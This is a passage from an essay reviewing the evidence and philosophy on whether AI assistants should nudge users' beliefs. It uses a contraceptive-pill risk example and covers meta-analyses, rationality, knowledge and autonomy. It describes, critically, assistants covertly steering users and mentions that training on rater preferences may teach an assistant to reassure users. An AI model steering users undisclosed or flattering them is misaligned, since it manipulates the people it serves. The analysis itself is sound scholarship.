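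Participants in that experiment answered every question themselves before seeing any advice, which is already a kind of forcing function. The extra friction might have achieved more if they had seen the advice first, as most users of assistants do. Another possibility is that information helps more than effort. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a partial explanation that left people to fill in the rest reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more.

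### Defaults

Defaults work because changing them takes effort, people may read them as recommendations, and people judge the alternatives against them. An assistant's defaults include the length of its answers, the sources it uses and whether it mentions the other side of an argument. Since most users will probably never change these settings, they could have more influence than any prompt or pause. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to assistants with different defaults, letting everyone change the settings, and later measuring their beliefs.

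The nearest evidence on default counterarguments comes from *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which people judged questions with the help of a language model. Some also saw model-written arguments for each of the two possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, these participants were more accurate than those who saw no such arguments. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. Participants also couldn't turn the arguments off, so the experiment doesn't show how many users would keep them on.

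Evidence on answer formats has the same limitation. Bo and colleagues' participants could not ask for the missing final answer, whereas a real user would simply ask for it. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw plain answers opened none of the links in about 44 per cent of cases, even though the links were prominent and the questions were hard. In those cases, a default source could affect what people believed only through its name or through the information the model had taken from it.

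### The dispute over how well nudges work in general

Direct evidence is scarce, so developers might look to research on nudges in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of choices in areas such as food, money and the environment. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (corrected from 0.45), which means the average nudged person does better than about 67 of every 100 people who were not nudged. Defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice worked better than changes to the information people received.

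Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average of published studies will be too high. After modelling this selection, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person does better than only about 52 of every 100 people who weren't nudged. Effects varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

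DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided publication bias by obtaining the complete records of two American organisations that run nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The difference is due partly to publication bias and partly to the journal trials being smaller and testing different kinds of nudge. This suggests that nudges usually have a real but small effect.

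Accuracy prompts show the same pattern. Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis included every eligible experiment their group had run, whatever the result, so publication bias cannot explain the 10 per cent fall it found in intentions to share false headlines. On real platforms, the falls were between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent, and only among people who had recently shared misinformation. This evidence does not settle how well nudges improve belief, because the general dispute over nudges is almost entirely about what people do.

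### How long the effects last and who benefits least

The effect of a single accuracy prompt probably wears off within hours. Lin and colleagues found no detectable effect on Facebook over the full three weeks, during which people saw an average of 3.2 prompts. On Twitter, where people saw about three a day, the effect did not fade during the campaign, but the team had made 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. An assistant that puts the same disclaimer under every answer lacks this variety. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing the disclaimer they tested, but their experiment was too short to check, with half the participants finishing in under ten minutes. The experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues, which took 24 minutes on average, and Ghosh and colleagues, which took about an hour, were also too short to show whether a warning or a question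 still works the hundredth time.

Accuracy prompts often help least where there is most room for improvement. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis, they had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. They worked better on people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, though they still had some effect on those who got every question wrong. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that prompts did not improve sharing in countries where more people believed the misinformation. Ager (2026), in *When Do Accuracy Prompts Reduce Fake News Sharing?*, considers it unclear whether prompts help the people most susceptible to sharing fake news.

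Forcing functions have a similar weakness. Buçinca and colleagues found that they mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also disliked them, and an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects ordinary consumers to abandon systems that demand such effort, though doctors and lawyers may tolerate them. Ahlstrom-Vij's worry about help that people are free to decline therefore applies to forcing functions too, because even if an assistant imposes a pause or a warning on every user, a user can wait out the pause without thinking.

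## Whether a nudged belief can be rational or amount to knowledge

A nudge that leads more people to believe the truth may still make their beliefs irrational. Miyazono calls this the irrationality problem and considers it the most urgent one for anyone who recommends epistemic nudges over stronger forms of epistemic paternalism. A related question is whether people who believe a truth because of a nudge know it or just happen to be right.

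### The irrationality problem

The argument runs as follows.

1. Many nudges work through framing, which is the choice between equivalent ways of stating a fact, or through inertia, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever is already in place.
2. Framing and inertia have nothing to do with whether a claim is true.
3. It is irrational to hold a belief because of something that has nothing to do with its truth.
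4. So many nudges make people's beliefs irrational, and a nudge meant to improve beliefs defeats its own aim.

Two users with the same background knowledge could draw opposite conclusions from the same figures about a pill. One reads that 6,998 in 7,000 women taking it have no blood clot and concludes that it is safe, while the other reads that 2 in 7,000 have a clot and concludes that it is dangerous. The wording must have determined at least one of these conclusions.

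The argument applies only to nudges that trigger a heuristic, not to those that block a heuristic or inform people. It also assumes that being rational means following the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer prefers an ecological standard, by which a way of thinking is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it. Responding to frames might meet that standard. Critics object that the ecological standard confuses usefulness with rationality. Miyazono sets the dispute aside and keeps the stricter standard.

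The problem is worse for beliefs than for choices. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension by default, some stay in out of inertia, which isn't a rational way to choose. But they will have more money in old age, as the employer intended, and this easily outweighs the fault in how they chose. An epistemic nudge has no such separate benefit, because its purpose is to give people better beliefs. A developer who defended one by pointing to users' healthier choices would be defending ordinary paternalism. A developer who thought that only truth mattered in a belief could dismiss the problem, since a true but irrational belief would then be a complete success. Miyazono accepts this but looks for a defence that people with a wider view of epistemic value could also accept.

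The irrationality problem also gives filters an advantage over nudges. A user who reads a filtered reply can form a rational belief from incomplete evidence, while a nudged user may form an irrational belief despite having all the evidence.

### Miyazono's two conditions

Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational, but argues that a nudge is still justified if it makes the person more likely to form a true belief and no more likely to form an irrational one. Miyazono leaves open whether any real nudge meets both conditions.

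Some nudges would meet only the truth condition. Suppose people overestimate how many accidents vaccines have caused, and a health authority mentions an arbitrary low number before asking them for an estimate. The number may bring their estimates closer to the truth, but it is irrelevant to the question, and the authority could have left it out.

Miyazono argues that framing is different because information has to be worded somehow. If the wording of an ordinary answer would have swayed the user anyway, a nudge only replaces one irrelevant influence with another. A belief that depends on a frame is equally irrational whether someone chose the frame or it came about by accident. Critics of nudging often reply that although some wording is unavoidable, choosing it to influence people is not. That may matter morally, but it doesn't affect how rational the belief is.

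This also reduces the filter's advantage. A filtered reply still has to frame the figures it keeps, so the same influence can affect the beliefs it produces. Miyazono adds that hiding information about side effects could push some people toward conspiracy theories, in which case a filter might also be worse at producing true beliefs.

The weak point in this defence is that neutral wording may be possible. For example, an answer could state that 2 women in 7,000 have a clot and 6,998 do not. Miyazono replies that someone who reads a neutral answer is still sensitive to framing, because they would have judged differently if the wording had been slanted. But this shows only that slanted wording could have misled them, which does not make the belief they formed from the neutral answer irrational.

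Even a plain answer has to put one figure first, so it probably can't remove every irrelevant influence. But Miyazono's condition about irrationality concerns only how likely people are to form an irrational belief, not how irrational the belief is. Suppose the order of the figures in a plain answer moves users' estimates by 2 percentage points, while a reassuring opening moves them by 20. Something irrelevant has affected the belief in both cases, so the two replies could count as equal under the condition. If the condition also depended on the size of the influence, the reassuring opening would fail whenever the assistant could have given a plain answer instead. The claim that framing is unavoidable is more convincing for a newspaper headline or a warning on a packet than for an assistant's reply, which almost always has room for both figures.

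### Frames and defaults as recommendations

Levy and Gigerenzer hold that frames and defaults have some bearing on the truth because they are implicit recommendations, which it is often rational to follow. A doctor who says how many patients survive an operation probably thinks better of it than one who says how many die, so the wording reveals something about the doctor's opinion. Psychologists call this information leakage.

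Experiments suggest that people pick up on such information. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. People tended to infer that policymakers recommended the default option, and this inference explained part of the default's effect. Miyazono also describes experiments in which supporters of vaccination viewed vaccines more positively after reading how many people had no severe side effects than after reading how many did. The researchers considered this consistent with information leakage.

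In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy extends this explanation to most nudges. Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their strength, even if it is fast and unconscious. Levy's examples include the small advantage that candidates gain from being first on a ballot paper. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, some people simply number the candidates from top to bottom, and one estimate puts these ballots at 0.7 per cent of all votes. Officials draw the order by lot, so it tells voters nothing about the candidates' quality. But Levy suggests that the advantage probably arises because people take the top place as a recommendation, so a process that usually responds to reasons has misfired.

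Levy also discusses an experiment with lung specialists. Given a description of a patient, 54 per cent ordered a CT scan. When the description mentioned that another doctor had already ordered one, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The original researchers saw this as a bias, because only the patient's condition should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's judgment is evidence about what the patient needs. This seems right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the specialists gave that judgment the weight it deserved.

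Miyazono has three doubts about treating nudges as recommendations. First, if a frame worked entirely by giving evidence, it would not be a nudge by Miyazono's definition, so the argument would not defend nudges. Second, the experiments show only that leakage explains some of the effect, and the rest could still be irrational. Third, people may invent the recommendation afterwards to explain their choice. In a well-known study, the position of each pair of stockings influenced which pair shoppers chose, but the shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. This doubt is most serious for experiments that ask people why they accepted a default.

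Grundmann offers further evidence against Levy in a reply to critics. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line 37 per cent of the time, although they could see the line. In another experiment, more people paid for their coffee when a picture of watching eyes hung behind the machine. Grundmann concludes that social pressure explains these effects better than reasons do. But Asch recorded what people said in front of others, and the coffee experiment recorded what they paid, so neither shows that anyone's beliefs changed.

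### When the effect is larger than the reason

Piedrahita and Vermaire accept much of what Levy says about mental processes. They point out, for example, that when instances of something come to mind easily, that is some evidence that it is common, because people encounter common things more often. But they stress that reasons are easy to find. Needing iron in your diet is, in a sense, a reason to eat your car. Rationality depends on whether people give each reason the right weight, and a nudge can provide a real reason but influence people much more than that reason justifies.

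Suppose users who read a plain answer about the pill think it is as likely as not to be a good choice for most women. Other users read the same figures after a reassuring opening, which they take as a recommendation. How much the opening should change their belief depends on when the assistant uses such openings. If it uses them for 60 of every 100 pills that are a good choice and 40 of every 100 that are not, a reassuring opening is 1.5 times as likely when the pill is a good choice as when it is not. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

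The users' new odds should be their starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. They started at even odds, or 1 to 1, so their new odds should be 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60 per cent. If they instead move to 80 per cent, their odds are 4 to 1. That would be reasonable only if the likelihood ratio were 4, for instance if the assistant used the opening for 80 of every 100 good choices and 20 of every 100 bad ones. With the actual ratio of 1.5, the recommendation justifies only 10 of the 30 percentage points by which their confidence rose, even if the pill really is a good choice.

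The likelihood ratio depends on the developers' policy. If they gave every pill a reassuring opening, the ratio would be 1, and users should stay at 50 per cent. If the assistant used the opening for 95 of every 100 good choices and 5 of every 100 bad ones, the ratio would be 19, which would justify moving from 50 to 95 per cent. But users need some idea of how the assistant chooses its openings before they can treat one as strong evidence. A developer who wants the wording to serve as a recommendation could have the assistant state the recommendation and its reasons, which users could then question.

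So neither side is right about nudges in general. A nudged belief can be partly rational, and how rational it is depends on how far the person's belief moved compared with how far it should have. Parmer argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudged people can also reason well, because many heuristics are good rules, provided people can set a rule aside when they see a better way to reason.

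### Whether a nudged belief can be knowledge

Philosophers usually distinguish having good evidence for a belief from holding the belief because of that evidence. A juror may have heard conclusive testimony against a defendant but believe the defendant is guilty only because of the defendant's accent. According to evidentialism, a popular view of justification, this juror's belief is not justified and so is not knowledge. Nudged users seem to be in a similar position if they have the right figures but believe what they do because of the wording.

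Grundmann argues that such people can still have knowledge. In the example of the court's public relations manager, a follower of the leader named Mia already has overwhelming evidence that the leader is guilty of murder, but her loyalty keeps her from responding to it. The unflattering pictures make her dislike him, and her dislike makes her believe he is guilty. Grundmann thinks Mia may know he is guilty, because knowledge might require only a safe belief, one formed by a method that could not easily have led to a false belief.

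Whether Mia's belief is safe depends on what counts as her method. If her method is to believe the worst of people who look bad in photographs, it is unsafe, since anyone could use it to mislead her. But Grundmann argues that a method can include things outside a person's head. Suppose Bertrand Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. The clock works on even days, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15. Russell's belief is true every morning, but Grundmann's intuition is that he knows the time only on even days. Nothing in Russell's head differs between the two kinds of day, so the working clock must be part of his method. Mia's method could likewise be to form beliefs under Alicia's influence.

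Alicia's influence is safe only if she is a dependable nudger, which typically means that she knows the facts, wants people to believe the truth, and nudges them systematically and effectively. Mia must also have no good reason to doubt her new belief. Grundmann admits that it is controversial whether knowledge is safe belief and whether methods of forming beliefs can extend beyond the believer's head, so the conclusion is only that nudging can produce knowledge if both assumptions are correct.

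It would be hard to build an AI assistant that nudges this dependably. On Grundmann's account, a safe method leads only to true beliefs, both in fact and in situations that could easily have arisen. Suppose an assistant nudges a user toward 1,000 medical claims, of which 990 are true. If the user's method is to form medical beliefs under the assistant's influence, then not even the 990 true beliefs are knowledge. The developers could reply that the relevant method is narrower, such as forming beliefs about contraceptive pills under that influence, where all the assistant's claims are true. But they would need a reason for defining the method that narrowly. In a 2021 reply to Grundmann, Matheson and Joly Chock raise this difficulty, known as the generality problem, and Grundmann does not claim to solve it.

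Matheson and Joly Chock also object that on this account people could gain knowledge from a nudge without having any evidence. They compare a nudged person to Norman, a character in a well-known thought experiment who is reliably clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. When Norman suddenly believes that the president is in New York, most people judge his belief unjustified despite its reliable source. Grundmann replies that Norman has a reason to distrust the belief, because it looks like a hunch to him. By the same reasoning, users who discovered that an assistant had worded its reply to reassure them could lose any knowledge the nudge had given them, unless they also had reason to think the assistant was reliable.

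Nudges may be able to produce knowledge that evidentialists could accept. Matheson and Joly Chock point out that people's beliefs rarely have purely rational causes, so evidence might count as the basis of a belief even when the person also needed a nudge to form it. Piedrahita and Vermaire agree that a belief can amount to knowledge despite some irrational influence. If you watch security footage of someone picking your pocket, you know what happened even if you are too quick to suspect theft whenever you lose something, and you would have believed it without that bias. But they don't think the same holds for someone whose evidence would not have convinced them without the nudge. Grundmann doubts that Mia's evidence plays any causal role, because the pictures would have convinced her even if she had no evidence.

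Piedrahita and Vermaire think that enabling nudges offer a better route to knowledge, because these nudges remove a distraction and people then reach the right conclusion from their own evidence. People are lucky to get this help, but Piedrahita and Vermaire compare their luck to that of someone who narrowly escapes a lack of oxygen and then does their maths homework correctly. This route doesn't require the nudger to be a reliable guide to the truth.

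An assistant's reassuring opening about the pill may act as an enabling nudge if the post's claim that the risk doubles has frightened the user too much to weigh the figures calmly. If the opening calms them and they then work out that the increase is 1 case in 7,000, it has enabled them to know that the increase is small. But if the opening only offsets a misleading impression with a comforting one, their belief may be true without depending on the figures.

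Developers could find out which of these is happening by changing the figures and keeping the frame. They could tell some users about an imaginary pill on which 6,800 women in 7,000 have no clot. This also sounds reassuring, but it means 200 women have a clot instead of 2. If these users were much more worried than those who read about 6,998 women, the figures would be affecting their beliefs. If both groups were equally reassured, the frame would probably explain most of their reassurance, and on an evidentialist view few of them would know that the real pill was safe.

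### Nudges and epistemic character

Someone can gain knowledge from an intervention without becoming any better at handling evidence. In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio imagines a girl, Jenny, who believes whatever she reads, whether history or fantasy. Her parents remove all the fantasy books. Jenny then reads in a history book that the Second World War ended in 1945. She seems to know this, but she is as gullible as before. Fratantonio concludes that teachers may need different methods for giving students knowledge and for improving their epistemic character, meaning their habits of gathering and assessing evidence.

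The philosopher Daniella Meehan argues that nudges have the same limitation as the parents' intervention. A nudge hides a person's bad habits without correcting them, much as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile, so the habits return once the nudge is gone. Meehan also thinks that nudges make people intellectually lazy, because reasoning abilities weaken if people don't use them.

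Fratantonio considers Meehan's argument too pessimistic. Studies so far disagree about whether the effects of a nudge last. Fratantonio also sees a tension in the argument, since it is unclear why nudges could change people's habits for the worse if they can't change them for the better. This reply is not decisive, because a nudge that saves people the effort of thinking might weaken their abilities without being able to improve them, as a plaster cast can weaken a leg but can't strengthen it.

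Fratantonio's other reply is more convincing. Some nudges catch people's automatic attention to make them think. The standard example is the picture of a fly in a urinal, which gets men to pay attention to their aim. A similar nudge in education might get students to ask themselves why they believe something. Meehan's worry about laziness doesn't apply to nudges like these, because people have to use their abilities to respond. Fratantonio doesn't claim to have shown that such nudges improve anyone's character, and the fly might have no effect on how men behave at urinals without one.

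For the user who asks about the pill, the nearest equivalent is for the assistant to ask them to guess the number of clots before showing it. A user who realises they have no idea, and then studies the answer, can end up knowing that the risk is small, because their belief depends on the figures. If the assistant asks the same kind of question about every alarming post, the user may eventually start asking it themselves, or may get used to waiting for the assistant to ask.

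## Whether nudges respect the user's autonomy

Autonomy is a person's control over their own life and judgments. Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges preserve autonomy because people keep all their options. Critics reply that people can lose control without losing options. The dispute over epistemic nudges is about how many of the five objections to filtering still apply when users can see all the evidence.

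### Free inquiry

A nudge restricts inquiry less than a filter does. When the health authority in Miyazono's *Epistemic Libertarian Paternalism* words its announcement reassuringly, people can still read about the vaccine's side effects, but the problem is that very few people might do so.

An option can be open even if few people use it. Few readers follow the references in an encyclopedia article, for example, but they are free to, and most don't want to. A nudged reply should be judged by whether the users who want the evidence find it. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the pill, and 300 of them would want to know that the risk doubled. If 280 of the 300 find this in the nudged reply, their inquiry is free, even though most of the 1,000 never look. If only 3 find it, the reply is little better than the one that didn't mention the doubling until its twelfth paragraph.

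Critics can answer that a nudge may also change what people want to know. Suppose the reassuring opening left only 100 users still interested in the doubling, and all 100 found it. The reply would seem to pass, but only because the opening had put off the other 200. Developers could guard against this by asking one group of users what they want to know before they see a reply, then checking whether a similar share of a second group finds that information. If a nudge passes this stricter test, developers can answer the objection about free inquiry.

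### Consent and disclosure

Developers usually nudge users without asking, just as they would filter without asking. One defence is that the interference is too small to need permission. *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* points out that even writing a nonfiction book might count as interfering with readers' inquiry for their own good, and that people need not get consent for every small act of help. This seems right about a single reassuring sentence, but it is less convincing when an assistant uses such sentences with the same person for years, because the influence adds up and the developers could get permission for all of it by asking once.

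Developers might avoid asking users about a nudge because they expect it to fail once people know about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed experiments, most of which showed some participants a message about the nudge. The message rarely changed what people chose. In one exception, it reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. Another experiment showed people products in order of carbon footprint, much as an assistant might list sources. Telling people about the order made no difference to their choices.

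*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference disappeared in experiments that also included a group without any nudge. Disclosure therefore doesn't seem to weaken nudges much. However, 103 of the 117 results concerned defaults, and nearly all came from online or laboratory experiments. The researchers measured people's choices, their intentions and their opinions of the nudge, so it is still unclear whether a disclosed nudge changes people's factual beliefs.

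Disclosed nudges may also keep working because people don't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen reports several studies in which about half the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. For example, a disclosure might reduce the share of people a nudge persuades from 60 to 50 per cent among those who understand it. If only half understand it, the overall share falls to 55 per cent, and an experiment with 150 people in each group would probably miss the change.

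Even a disclosure that everyone reads may tell them too little. The philosopher Philipp Koralus, in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, expects that a general warning that an AI may contain nudges would give people no more control than cookie banners do. Michaelsen proposes that, to prevent manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it aims to do. An assistant could tell users that it puts the reassuring figure first because relative risks tend to alarm people, but this wouldn't guarantee that they could resist the nudge. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. A transparent nudge could also be hard to resist, since users may know why a figure comes first without knowing how much it has affected them.

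Knowing about a nudge is different from agreeing to it. Users who understand a nudge and leave it on when they could turn it off have consented, so the autonomy objection doesn't apply to them. A nudge that users never learn about has the same fault as a secret filter, and it is harder to notice because nothing is missing from the reply.

### The nudger's judgment

Somebody has to decide which belief a nudge should encourage. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes the objection that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no way to comment on or correct the experts' decisions, so the experts have no systematic way to detect their own errors. Secrecy makes this worse, because users who don't know that developers chose a reassuring opening as a nudge can't tell the developers it was a mistake.

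Nudges on belief have an advantage over nudges on choices. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that correcting a flawed choice requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use the person's own "purified" preferences as that standard, but behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. For a belief about blood clots, the standard is how many women get them, which does not depend on anyone's preferences.

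The developers can still be wrong about that number, or about what it means for a particular user. A nudge makes such mistakes easier to correct than a filter does. For the user with an inherited condition, the doubling adds 1 case in 100. She can find the doubling further down the nudged reply, but the opening gives her little reason to read that far.

According to a recent argument against paternalistic science communication, an intervention can improve someone's belief about one question while damaging their beliefs about another. In the main example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it. He also knows that someone saw Scarlett, who had been through a bitter divorce from Green, leaving the house that evening. He doesn't tell Peacock, because she would make too much of it, and she correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the killer. But Wadsworth was also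 committing insurance fraud, and Peacock knows, though Mustard does not, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Peacock had heard about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud.

To avoid this spillover, Mustard would have needed to know what Peacock already knew. Scientists who address the public have the same problem, and most policy questions also draw on fields outside their expertise. If they stay within their own field, they cannot foresee how withholding a finding will affect beliefs about the others, and trying to foresee it requires judgments they are not qualified to make.

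Spillovers can be good as well as bad. But people can usually see what a piece of evidence supports, so removing evidence will probably do more harm than good to their other beliefs. This counts against filters more than nudges, which remove nothing. Emphasis also has spillovers, however. Someone who hears mostly about the jobs that climate policy will create may come to accept that climate change is serious, but also to believe that the policy costs nothing. Similarly, users who have read many reassuring replies about doubled risks may stop worrying about doubled risks in general. They should still worry if another drug doubles a risk from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, because that means 100 extra cases in every 1,000 people.

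### Respect

A developer with perfect judgment might still treat users disrespectfully by influencing them in ways that bypass their reasoning. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes a 2010 passage in which the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make this objection. They argue that a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it has still made a choice, though from a limited set of options, while a person who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message has lost some control over their own evaluations. To the extent that nudges reduce this control, Hausman and Welch find them "alarmingly intrusive". By this standard, too, a nudge can be worse than a filter, because it influences how the user evaluates the evidence.

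Sunstein argues that nudges respect people's agency by preserving their freedom of choice. He also rules out nudges with illicit aims, and thinks officials should be transparent and avoid manipulation. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that something is missing even from nudges that meet these conditions. In one example, a man who keeps kosher is sometimes tempted by bacon at lunch. The cafeteria owner puts the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He could have taken it, so the decision was his, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He also lived by his deep commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation. But the fact that the decision was his is not why he lived by them, since a good explanation has to mention where the owner put the bacon.

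Enoch compares autonomy to archery. When a skilled archer hits the bullseye by luck, the skill does not explain the success. Full autonomy likewise requires that people live by their commitments because they are in control. A nudge always weakens this connection between control and living by one's commitments to some degree, even when people know about the nudge.

The more effective a nudge is, the more it reduces users' autonomy. Suppose 60 per cent of users correctly conclude from a plain answer that the pill adds little risk. If a nudge raises this to 64 per cent, only about 6 in every 100 users with the correct belief owe it to the nudge. If it raises the figure to 95 per cent, about 37 in every 100 do. The small effects that researchers have found are therefore partly a point in favour of nudges.

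This account may not apply to beliefs. Enoch doubts that autonomy has separate value there. People may reasonably insist on choosing their own partner even if someone else would choose better, but it would be irrational to reject the answer of a colleague they know is better at mathematics just to think for themselves. If Enoch is right, users lose nothing merely by getting a true belief from an assistant. But someone who relies on a colleague has decided how far to trust them, and a user who doesn't know about a nudge has made no such decision. Beliefs about a pill also affect whether people take it, and Enoch's account clearly applies to that choice.

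Enoch argues that a loss of autonomy makes a nudge wrong only if the nudger owes the person better treatment. Someone who waits until after a good dinner to discuss holidays, because their partner is then more likely to agree, may owe the partner a fairer discussion. A shop that plays pleasant music probably owes its customers less. An assistant that invites people to ask about their health seems closer to a partner or a doctor than to a shop. The objection that nudges disrespect users therefore still applies to assistants, though it is weaker when users have agreed to the nudges.

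### Dependence and epistemic injustice

Meehan's worry about intellectual laziness still applies to nudges that replace thinking. Koralus gives an example of how the harm could appear much later. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension from their employer without making any decisions, so it was sensible not to think about retirement planning. When reforms required them to plan for themselves, that habit became a disadvantage. A default that suits people now could similarly leave them unprepared when circumstances change.

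Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, accepts that some nudges are permissible and even called for, but argues that approving them one at a time does not justify a whole programme of them. Such a programme risks what Riley calls reflective incapacitational injustice, in which some people get less chance than others to develop or use their capacity for critical reasoning.

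An assistant that adapts to its users could easily cause this. It might give the full figures to people who write like scientists and a reassuring summary to people who make spelling mistakes. After 100 health questions, the first group would have had 100 chances to compare risks and the second group none, although it probably needed the practice more.

A defender of nudges can reply that nobody has time to reason about everything, so a nudge on a minor question leaves people more attention for important ones. This argument is strong for people who would not have thought about the question anyway, but weak for a user who has just asked about it.

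### Whether nudging is inevitable

Miyazono's point that information has to be worded somehow also supports a moral defence of nudges. Sunstein argues that it is pointless to want a world without nudges, because every choice has to be presented in some way. An employer, for example, has to enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them decide. If the order of the figures in a reply will influence users anyway, the developers may as well choose an order that helps users.

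Koralus replies that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest, so many choices can be worded in several ways with much the same result. Koralus also objects to calling every arrangement choice architecture, as Sunstein does even for a full moon. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling their layout urban planning would not show that planning is inevitable.

Enoch's reply does not depend on how common framing effects are. If the cafeteria owner had put the bacon out of the way for an unrelated reason, its position would have influenced the customer just as much. But that position would usually be a minor detail in explaining his choice, whereas a deliberate attempt to steer him would not be. Nudging can therefore reduce autonomy more than an accidental arrangement does, even if no arrangement is neutral.

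An assistant composes every sentence of its reply, so developers have no existing arrangement, like the shelves in a cafeteria, that they could leave alone. This supports the argument that nudges are inevitable, since some figure has to come first and may influence the user. But developers can also decide what the sentences are for, which weakens the argument because they don't have to choose the first figure for its influence.

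Sunstein's best response is that developers who know how each order affects users cannot pretend not to know. Suppose a test finds that 70 per cent of users can state the added risk after reading one version of a reply, but only 50 per cent can after reading another. Choosing the worse version to avoid influencing anyone would be perverse. But the better version helps users understand the answer to their own question, which is what they wanted. It would be different if developers chose the version that convinced the most users that the pill was safe. That version might convince 90 per cent of them while only 40 per cent could state the risk. So the inevitability argument justifies careful wording, but not judging the wording by how many users end up agreeing.

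An assistant may steer users without any developer intending it. For example, if the people who rate its replies during training prefer reassuring ones, it may learn to reassure users. Enoch leaves open the possibility of such "structural" nudges. If developers notice the pattern and keep it because they like its effect on users' beliefs, they are nudging deliberately.

### Private, tailored and repeated nudges

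Conversational AI makes nudges harder to control. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the objection that citizens have difficulty keeping nudgers in check because nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates. Customers in a cafeteria all see the same shelves, but people talk to an assistant in private, and it can word each reply differently. They may never find out that it reassured some of them and alarmed others.

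Sunstein thinks tailoring nudges to individuals improves them. Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, and a larger effect on people who don't need them and dislike them. AI could direct help to those who need it. Koralus answers that tailoring conflicts with the transparency Sunstein demands, because people who get different nudges have no shared experience to discuss. Koralus also doubts that anyone would pay for an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and concludes that many tailored nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the assistant.

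Koralus's main argument is that widespread nudging by AI assistants would make it harder for societies to correct their mistakes. Science and most markets adapt without a central authority because researchers test one another's work, and buyers and sellers respond to what they see around them. A nudge relies on its designer's model of how the world works. If people make most of their decisions through assistants with the same model built in, they will have fewer chances to discover where it is wrong. Companies will also learn to exploit the assistants' criteria, as some already do by selling ways to appear in ChatGPT's answers. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale could become a kind of "soft totalitarianism".

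If 5 per cent of 10,000 doctors are wrong about a pill and each doctor advises 100 women, 50,000 women get bad advice, but many of them can find someone whose doctor disagrees. If a single assistant with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong advises all 1 million women, the expected number is also 50,000, but either none of them or all of them will get bad advice. If all of them do, no woman hears a different opinion from anyone else's assistant.

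However, an assistant that gave everyone the same mistaken plain answer would also create this danger, even without nudging, so competition between assistants might help more than a ban on nudges. Koralus also cites an analysis by Maier and colleagues that found little or no average effect of nudges. That finding supports the claim that framing is avoidable, but makes it less likely that nudges will control what a society believes, unless tailoring makes them much stronger. Koralus acknowledges that decentralised systems do not always find the truth.

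### A Socratic assistant

Koralus proposes that assistants should help people as a good philosophy tutor does, by raising questions and leaving students to answer them. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgment would survive an appropriate range of further questions. For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables, and would order the same after careful thought. If the delivery app shows a large sign for today's most popular dish, fear of missing out may lead them to a choice they would not stand by on reflection.

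A Socratic assistant could ask the pill user how many women in 7,000 had clots on the older pill, and whether anything in the user's family history raises the risk, instead of offering reassurance. The second question could reveal the inherited condition that a filter or a reassuring opening would not bring up. Questions let users add what they already know, which reduces the risk of spillovers.

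But questions can steer people too, as Koralus accepts. An assistant that asked only whether the user knew that pregnancy also causes clots would be arguing for the pill. Koralus therefore requires that the assistant itself seek the truth. Someone's fallible judgment would still shape the inquiry, because, as Koralus says, a tutor's own view will guide which questions come up, even though students may answer them differently.

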